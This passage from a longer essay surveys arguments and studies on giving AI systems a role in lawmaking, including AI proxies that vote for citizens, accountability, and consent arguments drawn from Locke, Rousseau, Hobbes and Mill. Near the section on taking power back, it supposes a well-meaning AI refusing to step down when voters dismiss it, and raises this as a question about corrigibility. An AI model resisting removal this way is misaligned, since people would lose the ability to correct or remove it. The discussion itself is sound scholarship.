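Another project had GPT-4 write new statements that people with different opinions might accept. In a test on abortion policy, 84 per cent of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Lazar and Manuali suspect that such statements may win agreement by being vague. They also doubt that a shortage of proposals is what holds politics back.

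Lazar and Manuali's main reason for keeping language models out of formal decisions would hold even if later models summarised more faithfully. People with conflicting interests need a fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable way to settle disputes. A majority vote can meet these conditions, provided a constitution protects basic rights and persistent minorities. Anyone who loses can see that more people voted the other way. When a language model picks the winner, the losers can neither inspect how it decided nor rule out that someone steered it. Lazar and Manuali say that language models cannot currently meet the conditions and "arguably will never be able to do so".

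An ideal AI would meet more of these criteria than this suggests. It would be fair and secure, and it would change its mind when someone found a flaw in its reasons. It might also find compromises that politicians had missed. It would still not be as simple as counting votes, because the losers would have to trust that it was honest and accurate. That is mostly a problem of knowing whether an AI is ideal, so the objection from conciliation is largely practical.

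Lazar and Manuali also think that language models can do little to bring opponents' views closer together. They point out that participants in these projects calmly discussed matters that hardly affected them, such as how chatbots should behave. Almost any method would look good in those conditions, including ordinary representative democracy. Real opponents have unequal power and a lot to lose, and Lazar and Manuali suspect that such people make concessions mainly when they meet face to face.

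Citizens could still meet under an AI legislature. As Kolodny remarks, people could come to understand one another's views even if their discussions had no influence on policy. But they would have less reason to make the effort, and they could no longer turn an agreement into law. They could still practise civic virtue by running a school or a food bank, but not by making laws. Lazar and Manuali would rather keep language models out of formal decisions and use them to help citizens govern, for instance by moderating online discussions or explaining complicated government services to people who struggle with the national language.

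### Answering for a law

Authorisation includes accountability, and a ruler that is not a person may be hard to hold accountable. Suppose a new law cuts disability payments to pay for hospitals, and a man loses his home as a result. In a parliamentary system, a minister would have to defend the law. People who thought it cruel would blame her, and she might be ashamed or lose her seat. An AI could defend the law at least as well, but it would have no career to lose and might be incapable of shame, and it is hard to see what would count as punishing it.

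Rulers are threatened with punishment partly to make them careful, but an ideal AI would be careful without the threat. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that blame also matters for another reason. They expect people to feel uneasy at the thought of a machine sending them to prison, even if the sentence is just. One explanation for this unease is that a human judge could have been in the defendant's place, but they doubt that this possibility is enough. If a society chose its lifelong rulers by lot in childhood, anyone could have become a ruler, but that would not make the society democratic.

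Sparks and Jayaram propose instead that officials and citizens should be able to judge each other. A judge condemns a man for what he did, and he can resent her for condemning him. In a caste system, by contrast, members of the lower castes are not supposed to blame those above them. People can criticise an automated system, but it makes little sense to resent it, because it has no good or ill will towards anyone. Sparks and Jayaram are not sure how much this matters. They think a marriage would be missing something essential if neither partner could resent the other, but add that society is not like a marriage.

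The comparison with caste seems weak when the ruler is a machine. A servant is not allowed to blame his lord because the lord is supposedly too high above him. He doesn't blame a drought because there is nobody to blame, and this doesn't make him anyone's inferior. The man who lost his home might still want someone to answer for it. He could blame the people who designed the AI, but the further they are from the decision, the more plausibly they can say that they did not foresee it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues find a similar gap in existing law, which lets companies use AI on a large scale but does not make clear who is responsible when the AI effectively makes the decision.

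Sparks and Jayaram set aside advanced AI that has something equivalent to a will. People could perhaps blame such an AI, and it might even feel shame, but its subjects would depend on its will, as the slave depends on her kind master's. Better technology could not remove both problems, because making an AI more like a person would help it to answer for its laws but also make it more like a master. Anyone who thinks that rulers must be open to blame and that nobody should live under a master therefore has an objection in principle to rule by an AI. It is less clear whether Kolodny would share the worry about masters, since he was contrasting natural individuals with collectives, not with machines that have wills.

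Citizens might not need to blame or punish the AI if they could remove it. Removal would work even if the AI felt nothing, and if everyone had one vote on whether to keep it, they would again have an equal say on at least one important question. Lovett and Zuehl consider small societies in which elders make all the decisions but keep their position only while the community accepts them. They argue that the members jointly author the elders' rule but not the elders' decisions. In the same way, citizens who could remove an AI would author its rule but not its laws. This would be true even of Lechterman's algocrat, which sets the aims of policy by its own judgement.

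Removing the AI is also a clumsy remedy. The man who lost his home objects to one law, but to get rid of the AI he would have to persuade most voters to risk thousands of laws they like. Voters have a similar problem with political parties, though they can often find a rival party that would keep most of the existing laws. A power to repeal single laws would be more useful to the man, and it would make citizens part authors of the laws they chose to keep.

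Any such power is worth little if people cannot use it. Lovett and Zuehl observe that the labourers who built the pyramids had no real option to stop, because their rulers would have executed anyone who began to organise the others. An ideal AI would not punish organisers, but citizens would still need to be able to organise without its help and to know how to govern once they had switched it off. After fifty years without a parliament, few of them might have any experience of governing.

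## AI systems that vote or negotiate for each citizen

Each citizen could have an AI proxy that votes or negotiates for them by predicting what they would choose. The laws would be whatever most proxies supported. This seems to answer both objections to having a single AI rule everybody. Citizens would have equal votes because each has one proxy. And if a proxy decides as its citizen would have decided, the decision may still be the citizen's own.

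In 2018, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen an AI proxy that votes for them, which he called augmented democracy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) places the idea between representative and direct democracy. At an election, voters have to accept all of a party's policies together, because hardly anyone has time to judge each one. A proxy would have the time, so a voter could support one party's policy on pensions and another's on schools. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) suggests that proxies vote on every legislative proposal. Their owners would decide how much freedom to give them and could step in at any time.

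### Predicting a vote

Developers build proxies by collecting some answers from people, training a model to predict the rest, and combining the predictions with a voting rule. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tried this with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website called Brazucracia, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the candidates' programmes, such as curbing tax evasion or privatising more state-owned companies. The 67 policies made 2,211 possible pairs, and each volunteer judged about 33 on average. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and tested them on the other half.

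The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7 per cent of the time, and the next best, GPT-3.5 Turbo, 70.4 per cent. Guessing would be right half the time. These models are now old, and newer ones might well do better. The researchers also tried a simple rule, predicting that left-wing volunteers would always choose Lula's policies and conservatives would always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right between 65 and 77 per cent of the time when both policies came from the same candidate, where the rule gives no answer. So their predictions reflected more about people's opinions than whether they were left-wing or conservative.

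However, the models in this test were not given any of the volunteers' own choices. They learned from other people's choices and were given facts such as each volunteer's age, sex, education, location and political leaning. A proxy built this way votes as people similar to its owner tend to vote, so it would not suit someone who disagrees with most people like them. In another test, one model was also given some of each volunteer's own choices, and its predictions then more accurately reflected what the whole group wanted.

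To measure what the group wanted, Gudiño and colleagues calculated each policy's win rate, the share of its comparisons in which people chose it. They then checked how well a small sample could reproduce the win rates for all 267 volunteers, on a scale where 100 per cent is a perfect match. A random 5 per cent of the volunteers, about 13 people, scored roughly 30 per cent. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised the score to about 75 per cent. The models helped less when the sample was larger.

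### When errors cancel and when they do not

A model that is wrong about a quarter of individual choices can still describe a group well, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 60 of every 100 citizens support a law and their AI proxies are right 76 per cent of the time. About 46 supporters' proxies vote for the law, and so do about 10 opponents' proxies by mistake. The law passes with about 55 per cent of the vote, as the majority wanted.

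If the proxies are right about 70 per cent of supporters and 84 per cent of opponents, their overall accuracy is almost the same, at 75.6 per cent. But only 42 supporters' proxies and about 6 opponents' proxies vote for the law, so it fails with 48 per cent of the vote, although most citizens support it.

In the Brazilian data, all six models predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices better than those of people without degrees. Gudiño-Rosero therefore argues that anyone asking whether a proxy is accurate must also ask "accurate for whom". The models' answers could also depend on which policy came first in the question. Gudiño and colleagues concluded in 2024 that language models were not ready for full systems of augmented democracy. These objections are practical, because an ideal AI would not have these defects.

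### Proxies that draft and bargain

In the Brazilian experiment, people chose between policies that politicians had already written. Other researchers use predicted preferences to write new texts. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, ran the test on abortion policy described earlier. They first asked 100 US residents for their opinions in their own words. A language model then did two jobs. It predicted how strongly each person would agree with any given statement, and it wrote statements that a particular group should like. The system worked as follows:

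1. It looked for a statement that 20 of the 100 people would all rate as highly as possible.
2. It added the statement to a list and set those 20 people aside.
3. It repeated this with the people who remained until it had five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that, if the model's predictions are accurate, this method doesn't ignore any large group with similar views. For example, if at least a fifth of the participants would all rate some other statement 6 out of 7, at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate 6 or higher. The guarantee doesn't extend to every member of the group.

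Of the 100 people who rated their assigned statements, 84 did so very favourably. They were a new sample whose opinions the system had not used, so the result suggests that the five statements describe the range of American opinion well, which is different from predicting each person's vote. The result also leaves open which single abortion law a country should adopt when its citizens hold five different views.

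The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, looks for a single statement that a group can agree on. Groups of about five people in Britain wrote down their opinions on questions such as the minimum wage. The system drafted group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and combined the predicted rankings with a voting rule. The members criticised the drafts and then chose a final statement. According to Gudiño-Rosero, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead, and rated them as better at reflecting minority views. However, agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on a law that will cost some members money.

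In 2022, Koster and colleagues at DeepMind published "Democratic AI", an experiment in which people played an online game for money. Players received unequal sums and decided how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund, which grew before the players shared it. The researchers used simulated players that imitated people to train an AI system to find a rule for dividing the fund that would win votes. The resulting rule partly made up for unequal starts and penalised players who contributed little. Real players then tried this rule and rules that humans had designed, and a majority voted for the AI's rule.

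In more recent work, proxies discuss policy with one another. Gudiño-Rosero used the legislative records of members of the Swiss parliament to build AI agents that represented them, and had agents from the same party agree on joint statements. The statements covered a wider range of views within the party than its official communications, though mainly for parties of the left and centre.

Bargaining requires more information than voting. To vote on a new bus route, a proxy needs only its owner's yes or no. To negotiate, it also needs information on how much she would pay for the route and whether she would give up a library for it. Her choices between pairs of policies show which she prefers, but not by how much. With information about these trade-offs, millions of proxies could perhaps find compromises that no parliament has time to look for. But they would also make many small trades between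 values that most owners would never hear of.

### What makes a vote one's own

A proxy's right to cast a citizen's vote depends on her authorisation, not on how well it predicts her choice. A stranger who guessed how a woman would vote and sent in a ballot in her name would commit fraud even if he guessed correctly. But if the law allowed her to send her brother to vote for her, his vote would count as hers even if he misjudged what she wanted.

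Proxies have an advantage over a single AI that passes whatever laws the citizens would have passed, because each citizen could appoint, correct and dismiss her own proxy without having to persuade anyone else. But a citizen who doesn't examine her proxy's votes has still delegated the decisions. The appointment is more clearly her own decision than the votes are, just as a community that keeps its elders in office chooses to be ruled by them but doesn't make their decisions. If her proxy votes on 800 bills a year and she examines three, she has governed herself in the ordinary sense only on those three.

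A citizen may also have no view for a proxy to predict. Most people have no opinion on how long a country should store its emergency grain. If a citizen thought about it for an hour, her answer might depend on which article she read first, and a proxy that votes anyway is choosing for her. An ideal proxy could abstain or ask her instead. Where two laws are on a par, Chang would say that the citizen has to commit herself to one of them, and a proxy does not make that commitment for her by predicting that she would.

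Someone must also decide what the proxy should aim for. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) gave a language model biographies of voters and asked it to predict their votes on policy proposals. The model had separate instructions for acting as a "delegate", which follows what a voter wants, and as a "trustee", which looks after the voter's long-term interests. The two sets of instructions sometimes produced different votes from the same biography. If a smoker dislikes cigarette taxes but wishes he could quit, a delegate would probably vote against a higher tax and a trustee for it. The smoker could choose between them himself, but if he picks the trustee, he can no longer defend its vote as the one he would have cast.

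### Changing one's mind

Lazar and Manuali object that proxies treat people's preferences as fixed, because the proxies work from an initial survey. Developers could partly solve this by repeating the survey. The harder problem is that people change their minds when they meet those who disagree with them, and a proxy doesn't give them that opportunity.

Suppose a woman in a city tells her AI proxy that she wants to ban cages for hens, and it votes for an immediate ban. At a public meeting, she might have met a farmer with nine years of payments left on his cages, and come to support a ban that started in ten years. A better proxy might predict how she would have responded to the farmer, but Lazar and Manuali think that seeing a dispute from an opponent's point of view, and changing one's position as a result, is valuable in its own right. The farmer might also accept defeat more easily from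 people who had listened to him.

They add that political argument brings out hidden information, and that people who take part in public life come up with new proposals instead of finding a midpoint between existing opinions. Many citizens take little part in such arguments now, but their elected representatives argue on their behalf, and a system of proxies that replaced the representatives would have to replace those arguments too. The Habermas Machine does better here than a proxy that votes alone, because its participants criticise drafts and can reconsider, although they communicate through the machine.

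Gudiño-Rosero fears that people who trust their proxies may stop trying to understand what they are voting for. If so, the right to overrule a proxy would gradually lose its value, because a citizen who had not followed politics for ten years might not know when to use it.

### Who chooses how to count

Even with perfect proxies, the result would depend on the rule for combining their votes, as it did in the power plant example. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that a people has no single collective will independent of the procedure used to find it. Methods differ in what they treat as representing the public. Opinion polls use a small random sample to stand for everyone, while some online platforms look for "bridging" statements, which appeal to people who otherwise have little in common.

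Suppose a country has 60 city residents and 40 rural residents, who are considering two plans for a petrol tax. All 60 city residents support Plan A, but no rural resident does. Plan B has the support of 30 city residents and 25 rural residents. Under a rule that counts supporters, Plan A wins by 60 to 55. A bridging rule favours plans with support in both groups, so Plan B wins. Even if the proxies reported everyone's opinion about the petrol tax perfectly, those opinions would not include a view on how much agreement between the groups matters. The country would still have to decide that to choose between the rules.

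Revel and Pénigaud conclude that such systems should help people find out what they have in common, and warn against making the results binding. They compare a good result to a compass, which shows a direction without fixing the route. If their only argument were that different rules give different results, it would count against any binding vote, including elections. Citizens usually accept an electoral system they didn't design, and they could accept a counting rule for proxies in the same way, perhaps by voting on it.

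Ordinary votes are easier to check than votes cast by AI proxies. If the proxies decide by simple majority, anyone can verify the count, but a citizen on the losing side cannot tell whether other people's proxies voted as those people would have. Those people could check their own proxies, but only if they worked out what they thought.

### A thousand votes from one model

Some people defend democracy because large groups can make better decisions than individuals. Lazar and Manuali doubt that AI proxies would preserve this advantage. They ask what would happen to Condorcet's jury theorem if language models voted in place of citizens, since the models might not think in as many different ways as people do.

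Majority votes could become less accurate if citizens' AI proxies all make the same mistakes. Suppose a question has a right answer and 1,001 voters are each right 55 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, about 551 will be right on average, and the majority will be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If each voter instead uses a proxy, and all the proxies run on one model and make the same mistakes, they will all vote the same way. The majority will then be right only when the model is, so if the model is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority will be too.

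Real proxies would not be identical, because they would have different owners. But even a small group that always votes together makes the majority much less reliable. If 100 of the 1,001 proxies vote together and the rest are independent, the majority is right about 72 per cent of the time. If 300 vote together, the figure is back to about 55 per cent, because when the 300 are wrong, the others almost never favour the right answer by enough to outvote them.

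Proxies would do much less harm if their mistakes were independent. If each proxy copies its owner's vote correctly 76 per cent of the time, it votes for the right answer 52.6 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 such proxies is right about 95 per cent of the time. A slight bias shared by all the proxies would therefore be more dangerous to a society than large random errors.

Using models from several companies would help only if the models made different mistakes. In the Brazilian experiment, Gudiño and colleagues found that the majority prediction of their models was no better than a single model's, possibly because the models tended to be wrong about the same choices. Human voters share errors too. An ideal AI would remove this objection where there is a right answer, but one proxy would then be enough, so the theorem would no longer be a reason to have so many.

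### People who cannot take part

The case for proxies is strongest when the alternative is having no voice at all. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, points out that local government decisions have large effects on people who lack the time, attention or resources to take part in them. Suppose a council holds an afternoon hearing about closing a night bus. The nurses who use the bus are asleep or at work, and the people who attend have cars. A nurse's proxy might misunderstand her on some points, but it could speak for her when she would otherwise go unheard.

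Caputo thinks such systems could extend to state and even federal lawmaking, where people would rely less on elected representatives' guesses about what they want. He is more hesitant about replacing human participation completely, even if the proxies represent their users faithfully. The objections about understanding and changing one's mind are also weaker in the nurse's case, because she was not going to meet her opponents anyway. A council could arrange hearings at better times or pay people to attend, but it could not do this for every decision.

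The people who most need a proxy may get the worst one. The Brazilian models were less accurate for people without degrees. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites evidence that language models can predict the answers of minority groups less accurately than those of majorities, and can caricature the groups they imitate. It also cites research in which models became more accurate and less biased when given more personal information about each individual.

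Better proxies for the nurse would therefore probably require a detailed record of her political opinions, which secret ballots exist to keep from the authorities. Lavi replies that people already reveal a great deal about themselves online and care less about political anonymity than they used to. Gudiño-Rosero is more worried that a government could use the records to monitor or manipulate citizens, especially if it became authoritarian. He suggests letting citizens control their own models and data, or building proxies only for elected representatives, whose records are already public. Proxies for representatives would protect the nurse's privacy but not give her a voice at the hearing. Caputo also describes a more limited system that would only tell her when a decision affected her. It would need less information about her and let her speak for herself, if she could get to the hearing.

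## Whether a people can hand over lawmaking by its own decision

A citizen who appoints an AI proxy gives away only her own vote. A country could hold a referendum on letting one AI system make its laws. If the proposal won, its supporters could say that the people had chosen their lawmaker, unlike the people of the country whose laws foreign officials secretly rewrote.

Their argument from consent runs as follows:

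1. Democracies rightly let representatives, judges and central bankers make decisions that bind everyone.
2. They are right to do so because the people have authorised these decision-makers through a fair procedure.
3. A people could authorise an AI through the same procedure.
4. So a people could give an AI the right to make laws.

The first step is hard to deny. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, and homeowners whose mortgage payments rise have never voted for the people who set those rates. But the government still sets the Bank's inflation target, and Parliament could take the power back by passing an ordinary law. Voters can also replace their representatives, and legislatures can change most of the laws that judges apply. The second step overlooks that people accept these arrangements partly because they can still change them. A referendum that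 gave lawmaking away for ever would authorise the transfer but leave people unable to reverse it.

### Making laws and making legislators

John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) argues that a legislature cannot transfer the power of making laws to anyone else, because the people gave it only the power "to make Laws, and not to make Legislators". Locke holds that the people themselves may decide who makes their laws. His rule would therefore forbid a parliament to install an AI as lawmaker by its own vote, but would not forbid the people to do so.

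Locke also limits the power a people can hand over. In his view, nobody can transfer more power than he has, and nobody has arbitrary power over his own life or anyone else's. A people can therefore authorise someone to make laws for the public good, but not to kill or enslave its members. Locke based this partly on the belief that human beings belong to God, which many readers do not share. An ideal AI would stay within the limit anyway.

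Locke also thought it mattered what sort of body held the power. When an assembly dissolves, its members have to live under the laws they made, so they have less reason to rob the public than a king or a permanent assembly has. An AI would lack this restraint because it would never return to private life. Locke also describes how early societies trusted "some one good and excellent Man" without any safeguards and suffered when worse men inherited his power. Developers keep replacing their AI models, so a people that trusted one version would need some reason to trust the next. These are practical objections, because neither an ideal AI nor its successors would have interests opposed to the public's.

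Locke says that even a good legislature holds its power only in trust, and that the people keep a supreme power to remove or alter it when they find that it has betrayed that trust. He therefore allows a people to appoint an unusual lawmaker, but not to give up the right to dismiss it.

### Lending out a will

Jean-Jacques Rousseau goes further than Locke in *The Social Contract* (1762), because he thinks that even the people cannot hand over lawmaking. He bases this on a distinction between will and power. To walk somewhere, a man has to want to go there and his feet have to carry him. Someone else could carry him, but nobody else could want to go on his behalf. In a state, the people supply the will by making the laws, and the government supplies the power by carrying them out. By this reasoning, an AI could run the tax office but not decide what the taxes should be. Rousseau writes that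 if a people simply promises to obey, it stops being a people, since all that remains is a master and those who obey.

This argument may rule out too much. Rousseau also rejected elected parliaments, and said that the English were free only during parliamentary elections. Anyone who accepts parliaments has to explain why their members can decide on a people's behalf while an AI cannot. Rousseau does allow rulers' commands to count as the people's will if the people are free to oppose them and do not. An AI might therefore publish each new law and give citizens three months to reject it by a vote. But if it published a thousand laws a year, citizens would probably not read most of them, so their silence would be poor evidence that they agreed.

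Rousseau imagined something like an ideal AI when he wrote that finding the best laws would take a superior intelligence that understood all human passions without feeling any of them. But his lawgiver could only draft laws, and the people had to decide whether to adopt them. Better technology could not meet this objection to handing over lawmaking, but the objection assumes that laws bind people only if they express the people's own will, which an instrumentalist rejects.

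Two of Rousseau's other arguments don't depend on it. He asks what right a hundred men who want a master have to choose one for ten who don't, and answers that majority rule must itself rest on an earlier agreement that everyone accepted. No real country began with such an agreement. Even so, a citizen who accepts majority votes about taxes has not agreed that a majority may end voting.

Rousseau's other argument is that parents may make decisions for a child but cannot give away her freedom for life, so every generation must be able to accept or reject its government. He adds that a government people could reject in this way would no longer be arbitrary. This argument therefore counts only against handing over lawmaking permanently.

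### Giving power up for good

Thomas Hobbes thought people had good reason to hand over lawmaking. In *Leviathan* (1651), he imagined people without any government agreeing with one another to authorise a ruler, who promises them nothing in return. Each subject counts as an author of whatever the ruler does, so a subject who complains about a law is complaining about his own act.

Hobbes made the arrangement permanent because he feared that subjects and their ruler would otherwise fight. If subjects could withdraw whenever the ruler broke the terms, someone would have to decide whether the ruler had broken them, and there was no judge above both sides. Hobbes had in mind a man or an assembly, but his reasoning seems to require only a lawmaker whose decisions everyone treats as final. An AI might suit his purpose better than a king, because it would not die and leave the succession in dispute.

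Locke replied that people would be foolish to guard against foxes and then think themselves safe with a lion. This is a practical objection, since an ideal AI would do no harm with its power. A better answer is that removing a ruler need not lead to war. Voters in stable democracies dismiss governments every few years, and both sides accept the result of the vote, although Hobbes thought they would have no judge to settle their dispute. An AI that voters could dismiss might keep the peace as well as one they could not, so a people would gain little by making its power permanent. Even Hobbes held that subjects no longer had to obey a ruler who could not protect them.

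John Stuart Mill's discussion of slavery in *On Liberty* (1859) gives a reason against permanent delegation. Mill thought the law should not enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, even if he signed it freely. The man's choices deserve respect because his freedom matters, and this choice would end his freedom to make any others.

People governed by an ideal AI would not be slaves. They could still choose their work, marry whom they liked and criticise the laws, and would lose only the power to change them. But their case is worse than that of Mill's slave in one respect, because he gives away only his own freedom. If 55 per cent of voters approved a permanent handover, the other 45 per cent would have to live under it too, and after eighty years hardly anyone living under it would have voted on it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues,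 2026) makes a similar point about present decisions on digital government, which will affect people who have not agreed to them and cannot yet take part.

Nobody now alive agreed to their parliament either, but the living can reform it, just as they can repeal an old statute. A defender of the AI might reply that this power is useful only for correcting mistakes, and that an ideal AI makes none. Whether permanent delegation is wrong in principle therefore depends on whether people have a claim to govern themselves that goes beyond correcting mistakes. Lovett and Zuehl think they have such a claim, but instrumentalists disagree.

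Mill's remedy would also be harder to apply. He only wanted courts to refuse to help the slave's master. If an AI made all the laws, including those on what the courts may do, the courts might be unable to refuse. A people would have to reserve the right to withdraw when it first handed over lawmaking.

The right to remove the AI could be stronger or weaker. If removal took a two-thirds majority, the AI would stay in power even if 60% of voters wanted it gone. If its authority ended after ten years unless voters renewed it, a public that could not agree would get its old powers back.

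### What taking power back requires

A legal right to end the arrangement is necessary but may offer very little protection. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament's consent for four years. By the time the act was due to lapse, the government had banned every party but the Nazis, and a parliament of its own supporters renewed the act.

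People also have to understand enough to know when to use the right. Engin and colleagues describe Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent people automated notices saying they owed the government money. Officials gradually removed human review, and hundreds of thousands of the debts later proved unlawful. It took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. Someone who receives a false debt notice at least has reason to suspect a mistake, but Engin and colleagues point out that other harms appear only in the pattern of many decisions, each of which looks reasonable. If an AI's laws slowly made small towns poorer, the harm might go unnoticed unless people outside the AI's control were collecting the figures.

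Somebody must also still be able to govern after the handover. Legal scholar Lawrence Solum's *Artificially Intelligent Law* (2019) retells a story he first published in 1992 that shows how this ability could disappear. A program helps a human trustee manage other people's money. It invests so well that people setting up trusts begin to require the trustee to follow its advice. She can now look after thousands of trusts because she does almost nothing for each. Eventually, someone sets up a trust without a human trustee. Everyone agrees to each step for a good reason, but by the end few trustees would know how to do the work themselves.

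A country could try to prevent this by leaving some subjects to a human parliament, or by having people make all the laws for one year in every ten. But if the AI made better laws, this practice would leave it with some worse ones, and the country would be more tempted to stop practising the better the AI was.

Finally, the AI has to accept dismissal even when it is sure the voters are wrong, because people can't really remove a system that steps down only when it agrees with them. AI researchers call a willingness to accept correction or shutdown corrigibility. A well-meaning AI might lack it. If the AI knew that the parliament voters wanted would start a disastrous war, its concern for them would be a reason to refuse to step down. If people have a right to remove it, a well-meaning AI would respect that right, but whether they have it even when they are about to make a terrible mistake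 is a moral question, not a technical one.

### Legal limits on delegation

American law has a version of Locke's rule. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its legislative power, but it may let others fill in the details of a law if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Supreme Court introduced that phrase in 1928, in a case about a law that let the president adjust tariffs to offset differences in production costs. 1935 is the only year in which the Court struck down laws for lacking such a principle. In 2025 the Court declined to make the doctrine stricter, as Caputo (2026) notes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*.

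The Court has been stricter about requiring Congress to delegate power clearly. In 1897 it ruled that the Interstate Commerce Commission could not set railway rates because Congress had not explicitly given it that power. Congress granted the power in 1906. Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency now needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great political importance.

These rules concern how Congress delegates more than who receives the power. A law that gave an AI a goal stated as an exact formula, as Coglianese and Lehr propose, might meet the test more easily than many existing laws do. A law that told an AI or a committee of professors to pass whatever laws it thought best would probably fail.

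Courts are more suspicious when the power goes to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the whole industry, including their competitors. In 2025 it let a private company help calculate charges on telephone companies because a government agency kept the final decision. A company's AI could presumably help draft regulations if an agency kept the final decision there too. If the AI's decisions were final and the company could change the AI's instructions, the arrangement would look more like the coal law.

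The US constitution also requires a member of the House of Representatives to be a person at least 25 years old who has been a citizen for seven years and lives in the state that elects them. Courts treat corporations as persons for many purposes, but no corporation can serve in the House. Americans could amend these rules. Germany's constitution forbids some amendments, including any that would abandon the principle that all state authority comes from the people, but it allows the German people to replace it with a new constitution. The law can therefore stop a legislature from giving lawmaking away, but it doesn't settle whether the people themselves would be wrong to do so.

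### The AI that ran Shanghai's traffic

Solum imagines a case in which lawmaking is delegated to an AI. He defines an "artificially intelligent law" as a system that makes legal rules, applies them, and uses deep learning to change them based on their effects. He contrasts this with DissoMaster, an early program that calculated payments in divorce cases. If a legislature required courts to follow DissoMaster, it would only be enacting a formula it could have written into the statute. A system that changes its own rules continues to make law after the legislators have voted.

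In his story, ten major roads, three highways, six light rail lines and twenty-three footpaths meet at one junction in a future Shanghai. Drivers find a way around every rule that officials make, and some traffic jams last for days. The city therefore hands traffic over to an AI:

1. It varies signs, lanes and speed limits at random and measures what happens to the traffic.
2. It keeps the rules that work and adjusts the fines. Passing an ordinary stop sign costs 2,000 yuan, but passing one that flashes, spins and changes colour costs 10,000.
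3. When it discovers a new kind of harmful driving, it invents a word for it, adds it to the traffic code and explains it in videos and on billboards.
4. It finds offenders by electronic surveillance, removes their vehicles with cranes, and imposes fines or, for serious offences, jail terms.

Within two years, traffic flows smoothly and some people want the AI to regulate other things. Solum then imagines similar systems in charge of greenhouse gas emissions, prisons and the prevention of terrorism. He expects much more opposition to these systems, because their decisions leave some people worse off and raise moral questions.

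Solum argues that people should compare such systems with the bodies that do the same work now, though he does not claim that anyone should build them. If a legislature can legitimately authorise an independent agency to make rules, it should be able to authorise an AI that responds to democratic institutions, explains itself and follows an intelligible principle at least as well as the agency does. An ideal AI would meet this standard. Solum also thinks an AI might acquire a sense of justice and learn when to make exceptions to its own rules.

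The comparison shows that a system isn't disqualified from an agency's work just because it is an AI. But the traffic system has more freedom than its purpose suggests. An instruction to keep traffic moving, like the general goals of the Clean Air Act, leaves a value judgement open. The system must decide how many days in jail are justified to make a journey shorter.

The comparison with agencies also cannot justify replacing the legislature, because the legislature is what oversees agencies. Solum suggests that a legislature's initial authorisation might be enough for democratic legitimacy. But that authorisation would provide much less legitimacy if no legislature remained to withdraw it.

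### Decisions to keep for people

Others would keep certain decisions for people. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), Caputo draws lessons for regulating AI from how American law controls government agencies. Agencies know more than the legislators and judges who oversee them, and they may drift from the public's purposes. Caputo suggests treating AI systems similarly, by giving them limited tasks, requiring them to give their true reasons and making them respond to public comments. For example, an AI might work out when a company's systems have become risky enough to need thorough testing, and an accountable person would then decide whether to accept its proposal. He suggests that humans might have to design the most important rules, such as those for autonomous military AI, or at least closely supervise their design.

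Most of these safeguards answer practical objections that don't apply to an ideal AI, which would not drift from its purpose or hide its reasons. Caputo would reserve some subjects for people because they matter so much to human life, but, as Kozlovski argued, high stakes alone don't determine who should decide. Caputo's case for public comments is stronger, because he thinks they make decisions more legitimate as well as better informed.

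In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo separates three kinds of government decision. Some apply fairly definite rules to individuals, such as whether someone qualifies for a disability benefit. Others make technical rules from scientific evidence. A third kind trades one value against another, such as how much safety to give up so that patients get new drugs sooner. He thinks AI could do much of the work on benefits and help experts with technical rules. But he says trade-offs between values need democratic legitimation, which technical systems cannot supply "no matter how capable" they are. For these decisions, he thinks AI should show people what the choice is and who would gain or lose. He also worries about "values laundering", in which officials pass off a political choice as the neutral result of a calculation.

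Laundering is a practical objection, because an ideal AI would be honest about its value judgements. Caputo's point about legitimation applies to any AI. It shows that an AI's abilities would not give it the right to decide, but it does not refute the argument from consent, because it does not show that a referendum couldn't give it that right. Expert agencies can't supply their own democratic legitimation either. They get it from Congress, and the question is whether an AI could get it from the people in the same way.

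He also says that oversight would be less necessary if AI systems were truly aligned with the public good. This claim is plausible for disability benefits, where the law largely defines the aim. It is less helpful for new drugs, because people who want them sooner and people who want them safer disagree about what the public good is. To serve it, a system would have to take a side or find a compromise that both accepted.

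Engin and colleagues go furthest, describing a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions that governments cannot legitimately delegate to algorithms, however good the results. It covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or require moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They say an accountable human must be present in the act of making each of these decisions, because someone must bear responsibility for it and, in their view, only a human can. They distinguish this from Weizenbaum's view because it does not rely on any claim that machines lack wisdom.

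They answer three objections:

- People could write the rules that the AI follows. They reply that these decisions are the ones that rules written in advance cannot settle.
- Another AI could check the first. They reply that this adds a link to the chain of authority without ending it in a person.
- Algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this, but say that it improves the decisions without providing anyone to answer for them.

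This is meant as an objection in principle, and it would apply even to an ideal AI and even after a referendum. Engin and colleagues treat consent as only one requirement of legitimate authority, alongside accountability, a traceable chain of authority and the ability to correct decisions. They add that people consent only if they can understand and influence what they are agreeing to.

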